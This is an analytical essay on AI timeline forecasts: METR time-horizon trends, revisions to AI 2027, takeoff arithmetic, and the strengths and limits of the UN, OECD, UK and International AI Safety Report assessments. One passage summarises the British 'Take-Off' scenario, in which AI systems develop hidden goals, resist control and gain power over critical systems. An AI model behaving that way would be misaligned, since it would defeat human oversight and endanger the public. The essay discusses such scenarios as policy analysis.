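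Reuters covered the panel's report on 1 July. The Express Tribune's version of the story, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), says AI's "task complexity is doubling every four to seven months", which might let it complete work that takes humans days or weeks. The panel had written "human programmers". The story leaves out both "programmers" and "software", so nothing in the sentence limits the claim to computing. The panel's report had already omitted the success rate and used "complexity" in the caption, so Reuters didn't introduce those problems.

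Yoshua Bengio chaired the international report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the difference in wording probably has little to do with access to the evidence. The panel had far more subjects to cover in a shorter document, but including "about half the time" would have added only four words.

### How much the missing words matter

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% adds more than a year to a forecast. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that AI will reach 80% success on tasks it now completes with 50% success in about 14 months, after the length of tasks it can handle doubles twice. The current version of METR's paper reports a four- to sixfold gap between the task lengths at the two success rates, which makes the wait 14 to 18 months.

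Dropping the word "software" from a time-horizon figure can mislead a reader much more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth from very different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A labour ministry that applied the software figure to nursing or sales could be wrong by decades.

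The word "complexity" adds a different mistake, because doubling a task's length does not double its difficulty or even raise it by a fixed amount. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

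All these omissions make AI sound more capable than METR found it to be, but the delay in publishing an assessment makes it sound less capable than it has become. The two-hour figure in the February 2026 international report matches METR's result for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. By November 2026 the best models were completing tasks of about a working week, more than 17 times as long. An official who relied on the report's figure would by then have badly underestimated AI's ability to write software, even after noting every caveat. Someone who remembered only that the figure was doubling every few months might have been less surprised.

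Coverage of METR's November update repeated the pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions that people often misinterpreted the original plot, then gives its doubling time as four months and omits the success rate. Faisal also gives four months. The original study's main figure was seven months, and METR had suggested only that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. Over two years, task length grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if it doubles every four.

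Both articles kept the most important new caveat, that AI is weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR had asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These two results are probably more useful than another estimate of the doubling time to a policymaker who wants to know whether AI can take over research and not just the coding.

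### The dates of the AI 2027 authors

The date in the title of *AI 2027* was a mode, the single most likely year, and a most likely year can still be improbable. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 47% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is an 80% chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027. Somebody who hears "they predict 2027" will call the forecast a failure if AGI has not arrived by January 2028, although the forecast gave a 72% probability of that happening.

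Kokotajlo and colleagues said in the essay that it depicted one of many possible futures. They did not add their note about the medians until 22 November 2025, six months after Vance's interview.

Their later forecasts use several milestones, which are easy to confuse:

- An automated coder is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It replaced the "superhuman coder" of the original supplement.
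- With a superhuman AI researcher, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-expert AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI when it compares its forecasts over time.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Most likely year 2027, medians somewhat later (Kokotajlo's was 2028) |
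| Later in 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland's median from the time-horizon method, corrected from August 2027 to November 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Medians of late 2029 (Kokotajlo) and early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Top-expert AI | Medians about 1.5 years earlier than before |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
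| September 2026 | Automated AI research | About 50% by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 (all the update's authors) |
| November 2026 | Top-expert AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later during 2025. He had put AGI at 2028, and by December he put automated coding, an easier milestone, at late 2029. Anyone who reported this as a slip from 2027 to 2029 would be comparing a mode for one milestone (2027) with a median for another (2029).

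In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier again, in large part because of METR's data. It had assumed that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. METR's data supports the shorter doubling time more directly than it supports the lower requirement.

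The group also revised its grading of its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they added a note raising the estimate to about 75%, which, counting from April 2025, would move that period to between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028.

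By August the forecasters trusted time horizons less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, and wrote that this made them somewhat more confident.

Less than three months after their August model, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they had been badly wrong. METR had estimated in a new report that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the August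 model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

The new forecast is more fragile than its headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", suggests. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Applying the same 80% share to those figures puts AI's effect between about 1.2 and 2.4 times. The group's methods put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which the text states but the headline omits. It relies heavily on one company, and a month earlier Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up of its own.

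### Who hears about a revision

It isn't clear how many of these changes reached the officials who knew the essay. Vance spoke about it in May 2025, before any of the changes were published, and nothing he said then shows which date he took from it. Axios later reminded readers that he had read the essay, but they could not have learned from that alone whether its date was still current.

Specialists followed the changes closely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covered the November forecast in detail, along with new predictions by Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and included a section on the many sceptics. An official whose staff read such blogs would have been well informed within days. An official who read the scenario in spring 2025 and didn't follow the later updates would probably still associate the group with 2027, which by November 2026 would have been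 roughly right, but only by coincidence.

A date is more likely than a distribution to reach policymakers intact because it is easier to repeat. A story also has to be set at a particular time, so *AI 2027* has a year in its title rather than a median and an 80% range. Qualifiers can also disappear when there is no story, as when a scientific assessment reported METR's statistic without its success rate. The IPCC's headline statements can omit ranges too, but its authors at least have fixed terms for likelihood and confidence.

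The forecasters have corrected themselves more openly than most people who make predictions. The AI Futures Project lets readers put their own assumptions into its model, explains its changes in both directions, and published a list of possible reasons for its November failure. METR shares its code and raw data and keeps a dated log of changes. In March 2026 it logged a correction to a mistake in its curve fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the calculation had included a penalty term and so had not found the best-fitting values.

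Bengio and colleagues had published their report the month before, with figures from METR's earlier calculations. METR could correct its own page, but not the copies others had made. Forty-one days after Kokotajlo gave the Senate an estimate, he and his colleagues replaced it in a blog post. The UN panel has promised to update its report during the year, which could help with its own figures, but it has no duty to tell a legislature that a witness has revised an estimate.

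## Existing AI assessments and the dispute over an IPCC for AI

By mid-2026, officials who wanted a more stable source than individual forecasters' blog posts could consult four expert assessments of where AI was heading. None of them forecasts a date for AGI, and governments did not negotiate the wording of any of them line by line.

In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report*, part of a series that governments requested at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. They took four scenarios from *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030*, a 2026 paper by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly rich countries on economic policy. In June, the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five possible futures for British policymakers. The United Nations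 panel released its preliminary report on 1 July.

| Assessment | Who appoints | Who reviews | Do governments approve the text? | Cycle | How the authors express confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Its Bureau, from nominations | Experts, then governments | Yes, the summary line by line | Six to seven years | Fixed scales for confidence and likelihood |
| Bengio and colleagues | The chair leads the writers; over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers | Outside experts, the advisers, companies and civil society | No | About a year, with shorter updates | Ranges, expert surveys and ordinary words |
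| OECD | The OECD | Experts contribute to the scenarios | Not line by line | None fixed | Calls all four scenarios plausible |
| United Nations panel | The General Assembly, for three years | The 40 members; wider consultation follows | No | A year, with briefs in between | "Broad consensus", without a scale |
| Government Office for Science | The UK government | Peer reviewers and expert workshops | A government office publishes it, but not as policy | None fixed; 14 months between editions | Gives no likelihoods |

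Of the existing AI assessments, the one by Bengio and colleagues has the review process closest to the IPCC's. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a combined draft then went to the advisory panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate", whereas IPCC authors must reply in writing to every reviewer.

The UN panel, by contrast, wrote its report first, within three months of its first meeting, and intends to consult outside experts more widely now that the report is out. The haste shows in places. In the disclaimer, for example, members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where they presumably meant "unanimous".

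The four assessments are also less independent than they look. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs another, and two senior advisers to the Safety Report, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also sit on the UN panel. The UN panel and the Government Office for Science both cite the Safety Report, which worked with the OECD on its scenarios. All except perhaps the OECD rely heavily on METR and Epoch AI for their trends, so agreement among the assessments may reflect these shared sources more than actual trends in AI.

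### Ranges, scenarios and missing dates

Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically, for instance because AI speeds up AI research. They find "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. The OECD's scenarios give this range some content:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
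| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but makes mistakes and needs a lot of help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer but struggles to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law |
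| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, and can revise its own broad goals | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

In the lowest scenario, AI can still manage only hours of work in 2030. The best models can already complete week-long software tasks, so AI would have to get worse at programming for this to happen. The scenario could still be right about other jobs, since the OECD's doubts about reliability and physical work don't depend on coding.

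None of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios includes an early plateau. In the two slow scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows only after 2028. Even the lowest capability score for 2030 means AI substantially better than what was available in mid-2026. Civil servants who test a plan against all five scenarios would therefore not test it against AI that stopped improving in 2026, an outcome the OECD and Bengio and colleagues had treated as possible four months earlier.

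In 2023 the office's staff built its scenarios from five major uncertainties, such as AI capability and international cooperation. They gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition the staff added job losses as a sixth uncertainty, rewrote all the scenarios and added a more cheerful one, "Augmented Growth".

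The experts chose the five scenarios for variety, so the number of scenarios can't be used to infer probabilities. One is called "Take-Off", but that doesn't mean a take-off has a 20% chance, and the office declines to estimate how likely any of them is. This approach is reasonable for preparing a workshop but less helpful to a department that can afford only one precaution, because the department has to guess the odds itself.

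In "Take-Off", the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and decades of scientific breakthroughs happen within years. The United States controls access to these systems, China is close behind, and both neglect safety in the race. The systems have developed hidden goals during training, resist control and have gained significant power over critical systems. The plot is close to that of *AI 2027* but set about two years later. "Take-Off" may have borrowed from *AI 2027*, or both may have drawn on the same research on deceptive AI and the same worries about China.

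A British government office has published a scenario in which AI advances rapidly and escapes human control. It appears alongside four milder scenarios, and the office does not indicate how seriously to take it.

The United Nations panel divides its forecast into stages instead of giving years. In the short term, it expects larger models and early agents that do real tasks. In the medium term, it expects networks of agents, AI that can reason about causes, and "established governance frameworks", though the frameworks seem optimistic. For the long term, it lists self-improving agents and an "exponential acceleration of the technology". The panel cites only one source in this passage, a foresight exercise by the AI Alliance Network, for a point about shortages of energy and data.

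Elsewhere the panel writes that the field is advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems", without mentioning there that progress might stall. This is a stronger claim about takeoff than Bengio and colleagues made, but nobody can test it because it includes no date or speed. The panel's examples of important gaps in the evidence include labour markets, biological misuse and the environment, but not when AI might automate AI research.

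### The numbers behind takeoff

The two international reports interpret the same evidence differently when they discuss whether AI is beginning to speed up its own development. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that the *AI 2027* team also used, AI agents do better than people at two-hour tasks but worse at eight-hour ones. Bengio and colleagues warn that such results may mislead because real research has vaguer goals and researchers often wait a long time to learn whether an idea worked. The UN panel calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because AI has improved since. Both points are sound, but neither group says which matters more, though that is the judgement an official would want from an assessment.

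Bengio and colleagues give odds from a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold speed-up. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since 18% would be a drop for the experts.

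The Safety Report also contains most of the inputs for a simple takeoff calculation. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, though the data allow anything from two to six. Multiplying the two gives 15-fold growth in effective compute. At that rate, and with no help from AI in the research, crossing Davidson's gap between 20% and full automation, which he put at a factor of 10,000, would take

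log 10,000 ÷ log 15 ≈ 3.4 years

Davidson's own simple version of the calculation gave eight years, so the newer growth rates more than halve it. But he allowed for a gap of anywhere from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million, which puts the estimate between about ten months and nearly seven years. Better measurements of chips and algorithms would not narrow that range much. Including this in an assessment could help governments see where more research is needed.

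Some of the arithmetic on these inputs is unreliable, even though more than 100 experts contributed. In the summary of the capabilities chapter, training compute grows 125-fold by 2030, but in the main text it grows roughly 3,000-fold. At fivefold a year, these figures correspond to three and five years of growth. The four years from publication to the start of 2030 would give 625-fold growth.

The writers also estimate that if algorithms keep improving at the fastest plausible rate, developers will need 10 to 100 times less compute for the same result by 2030. But four years of sixfold annual improvement would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300. The published range fits improvement of two to three times a year, the low to middle part of their own estimate. A regulator relying on that range might overestimate how long the compute thresholds in American and European law will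 stay useful.

The Government Office for Science adds a third version of METR's trend to those in the two international reports. It gives task lengths of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, which imply a doubling roughly every three months, compared with every seven months in the Safety Report. Over four years, task length would grow about 115-fold at the slower rate and more than 50,000-fold at the faster one. Two points are a poor basis for a trend, and the office sensibly warns against extrapolating from any single benchmark.

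The United Nations panel's best material on takeoff is about economics. It sets out forecasts that differ enormously:

- A conservative estimate, by Daron Acemoglu, has AI raising total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by less than 1% over ten years.
- Intermediate estimates have it raising GDP by 5–7% over the same period.
- In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold, real wages fall sharply and workers' share of income heads towards zero.

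The panel then reports a large survey in which the median forecast for the United States was 1.2% a year, which would raise productivity by almost 13% in ten years. Acemoglu's figure, though numerically close, is a total for the decade. The panel describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution in its main text, but in a footnote it describes the
 figure as total productivity growth, some of which would happen without AI. An official would need to resolve this discrepancy before comparing the figures.

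The same footnote reports that most of the disagreement in the survey remained after the forecasters had assumed the same rate of AI progress, which may be the most useful finding in any of the four assessments. Two economists could both expect AI to advance rapidly but disagree about whether productivity will grow by 1% or 3% a year. Knowing the exact date of AGI would not resolve that disagreement. A perfect timeline forecast might therefore settle less for a finance ministry than the argument about timelines suggests. A ministry worried about losing control of AI has more reason to care about the date.

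### Whose work they used

Tom Davidson, who built the takeoff model, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI are members of the Safety Report's writing group. Eli Lifland, one of the main forecasters behind the *AI 2027* timelines model, was an informal reviewer. The report does not list Ajeya Cotra or Daniel Kokotajlo as contributors.

People with very different expectations also took part. Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan, the sceptic who gave feedback on the RAND survey, were both senior advisers. The IPCC also asks researchers to assess their own field, and including people with different views is the usual protection against their favouring their own work.

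But the group could have made fuller use of this mixture. The chapter records that experts disagree about whether automated research will bring a rapid acceleration, and lists reasons on each side. It doesn't identify which assumption in Davidson's model Acemoglu would reject, or what evidence would change either man's mind. IPCC authors did a similar analysis for climate sensitivity when they worked out why the thermometer record and evidence from the ice ages implied different ranges.

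The writers looked beyond journals, citing two Epoch AI essays on the subject: Ege Erdil's *The Case for Multi-Decade AI Timelines* and another calling for experiments to settle the debate about runaway software progress.

None of the well-known modellers sits on the UN panel. The 386 references in its report don't include Cotra's report, Davidson's takeoff model, *AI 2027* or "Situational Awareness". The panel writes that "some forecasters expect" automated coding to accelerate AI progress, but it doesn't name them, and the source it cites in that passage is a Google blog post about how much of the company's code AI writes. Readers therefore can't check how the forecasters reached their view.

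Leaving the models out of the UN report is defensible, given their weaknesses. But officials will still hear about them, from a podcast or a witness at a hearing, and will find nothing in the report to help them judge what they hear. An IPCC-style assessment would have named the models and explained why its authors gave them little weight.

### Whether the assessments changed decisions

The strongest claim of influence comes from the Government Office for Science. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword that departments have used the earlier scenarios to "stress test policies". If so, several departments have used assumptions about AI in 2030 in their planning, which would count as adoption on the four-grade scale. She doesn't name a policy that changed as a result, and her office has an interest in demand for its work. However, an internal stress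 test may leave little public evidence, even when it works.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, each wrote a foreword to the Safety Report. Both praise international cooperation, but neither mentions the forecasts for 2030. Vaishnaw mentions "if-then" commitments, under which a developer agrees beforehand what it will do if its AI reaches a dangerous capability. Governments can adopt such commitments without settling when AI will reach that capability.

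The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had less time to influence anyone. Its report was meant to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after publication. Few delegations can have revised their positions in that time. The next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page.

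The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an assessment from outside this group, has a better claim to have changed a law. After vetoing a stricter AI safety bill in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked several academics for advice. In their report, published in June 2025, they recommended more transparency from developers and a system for reporting incidents. The following month, State Senator Scott Wiener added similar requirements to SB 53, which until then had dealt mainly with whistleblowers and public computing. Newsom signed the bill in September.

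The change between drafts is much better evidence of an effect than a minister's foreword. The academics also had advantages that an international panel lacks. They were advising one government that had asked for help with an upcoming decision, and they could recommend what to do. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and the UN panel's mandate requires it to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Avoiding recommendations protects their standing with governments that disagree, but makes their influence harder to trace.

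### Three designs for a permanent body

The idea of an IPCC for AI is older than any of these assessments. In October 2023, just before the Bletchley Park summit, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a proposal for an International Panel on AI Safety. Its seven authors included Dario Amodei, Jason Matheny, Eric Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who was then running the start-up Inflection AI. They wanted independent experts to report regularly on the state of AI, its risks, its possible effects and estimated timelines.

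This proposal stood apart because it asked for timelines, which would have made forecasts like Cotra's part of the panel's regular work. Suleyman and Amodei, who were among those proposing it, also had a lot at stake, since they were running companies whose progress the panel would have had to predict. They may have wanted an independent check on claims like their own, or an official body to confirm that their products would soon be very powerful.

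*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, another Carnegie paper, published in August 2024 by a larger group including Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, argued that one institution could not do everything. It suggested that the United Nations lead a broad assessment in which every country had a voice, while scientists ran a separate, more independent study of the risks from advanced AI. This division makes sense because a UN process is good at including countries but slow.

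Something close to an IPCC for AI now exists. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second report to risks from the most capable AI, partly to complement the UN panel. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first report had covered. Timelines would fit most naturally in their report rather than in the panel's work. But nobody has explicitly asked them to evaluate timeline models, the task envisioned in the 2023 proposal.

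In a 2025 paper, Rishi Bommasani proposes giving the leading role to NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences for AI researchers. He distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and forming a scientific consensus about it, and argues that no institution was doing the third for AI policy. He recommends that NeurIPS start with small pilots based on lessons from the IPCC. Bommasani is also a member of the Safety Report's writing group.

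NeurIPS could gather more technical expertise than any ministry, and its members could criticise a forecast without needing diplomats' approval. However, many of them work for AI companies or hope to, and a conference has no authority over governments. Bommasani anticipates and rejects two other objections, that AI researchers disagree too much and that policy is outside the conference's role. He seems at least partly right about the first, because researchers who can't agree on when AGI will arrive might still agree on which benchmarks are misleading, or that a particular forecast depends on a single weak assumption.

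### Whether reviewers can keep up

The most common objection to an IPCC for AI is that the field moves too fast. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows more than 1,200-fold in a six-year IPCC cycle and about threefold in a year. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. An annual report will therefore always be out of date on the latest models, but far less so than one published every six years.

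Forecasts in an assessment can go out of date even faster. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that experts gave AI a 50% chance of solving 75% of the problems in part of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by 2030. By the United Nations panel's figures, the best score on the benchmark's first three tiers had already reached 88% by spring 2026. The experts' median was wrong by more than three years, and the writers could not have known this when they finished.

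The assessors have adapted by publishing between their main reports. Bengio and colleagues release shorter updates, and the UN panel can issue briefs on urgent subjects. It published one in September 2026, less than three months after its first report. That is quick for a body appointed by the General Assembly, but Kokotajlo's estimate to the Senate that same month lasted only 41 days. The Government Office for Science was slower with its first scenarios, which it developed in 2023 and published in April 2025.

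A body that works at this speed can't keep track of every forecaster's median, and probably shouldn't try. It would be more useful on questions that change slowly. Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress, for example, stayed in her published model for years. The shape of METR's trend at very long tasks and the returns to software research have been in dispute for more than a year. Reviewers could say what evidence would settle these disputes and check each year whether anyone had produced it.

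### Whether there is anything to assess

Others object that AI has no equivalent of a climate model. Physicists can test a climate model against past temperatures and the ice ages, and every model must respect the conservation of energy. A timeline model predicts an event that has never happened, using quantities such as the "gap" that nobody has measured. A panel's approval might lead officials to trust guesswork more without making it any more accurate.

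This is a good argument against a panel that publishes its own date for AGI, but a weaker one against a panel that rates how much confidence the existing dates deserve. Charney's group made that kind of assessment for climate models in 1979, with simulations from only two teams. An AI panel could do the same for the models from Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project, and "low confidence" would be a valid finding.

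Forecasters also make smaller predictions that can be checked sooner. A panel could record what each model implies about benchmark scores, spending or the share of research that AI does, and publish the results every year. The FrontierMath forecast and Cotra's report both underestimated progress, and a longer record would show whether experts tend to do this or only did so in the well-known cases. Bengio and colleagues already recommend monitoring performance on realistic tasks and the rate of algorithmic innovation, which would supply some of the data.

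### Private data

Unlike climate modellers, AI companies keep much of the relevant evidence private. According to the United Nations panel, private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. A panel without better access would assess only the evidence that companies chose to make public.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the Safety Report's reviewers. Their staff could correct mistakes about their products, but reviewing a draft does not oblige a company to disclose anything. Staff could also object to passages they disliked while knowing facts the writers didn't.

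Supporters of a permanent body can reply that secrecy is a reason to create one. A company might show a trusted panel confidential measurements that it would not publish, and governments could eventually make this compulsory. The UN panel compares AI unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, where independent parties assess safety under common standards. However, regulators in those fields have legal powers, while neither international AI panel can demand a document. Until that changes, the most either panel can do is list what it asked for and which companies refused, which would be easy to publish and might embarrass a few of them.

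### Whether consensus mutes warnings

People who think AI could soon become very dangerous worry that a committee will remove whatever is alarming. The assessments so far only partly support this worry, since two of them still sound alarming. The UN panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Government Office for Science goes further and refers to harms that are "potentially even existential" if governments don't intervene.

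The committees were much more cautious about dates. It is easier for 40 people to agree that something terrible might happen than to agree on the probability that it will happen by 2029. It is also easier for a government to put off responding to a warning without a date, which makes even a strongly worded one much less useful to people who want urgent action.

Averaging the estimates would not solve this. Suppose half of a panel puts the chance of AGI by 2028 at 2% and the other half puts it at 40%. The average is 21%, which nobody believes. It would be more honest to publish both figures with each side's reasons, much as Bengio and colleagues reported experts' and superforecasters' odds separately. A government could then take cheap precautions based on the higher figure and ask for better evidence before doing anything expensive.

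### What government approval would add

Bengio and colleagues had full control over their text, as did the UN panel, whose members promised not to take instructions from any government. This let them write quickly and kept delegates from deleting unwelcome passages, as happened to Robert Stavins at the IPCC. That control also means any government can ignore the results without contradicting itself.

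The United States matters most, since most of the leading AI companies are based there, but it is not on the published list of those who nominated advisers to the Safety Report. That list includes China, the European Union and Rwanda. Two American academics sit on the UN panel, but in a personal capacity, so their membership doesn't commit the US government to anything. Line-by-line approval by governments would hardly help while the United States is staying away from the IPCC itself, and if it did take part, it could block any sentence it disliked.

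As a compromise, governments could approve only a page or two on the evidence, such as how fast training compute is growing and how little anyone knows about automated research. The scientists would keep control of everything else, including the forecasts. Delegates would still argue over the wording, but there would be less of it, and a delay would not hold up the full report.

However, governments can influence an assessment without editing its text. When the General Assembly created the United Nations panel, it restricted the panel to non-military uses of AI. The panel's members therefore cannot assess the military race between the United States and China that drives the plot of both *AI 2027* and the British "Take-Off" scenario.
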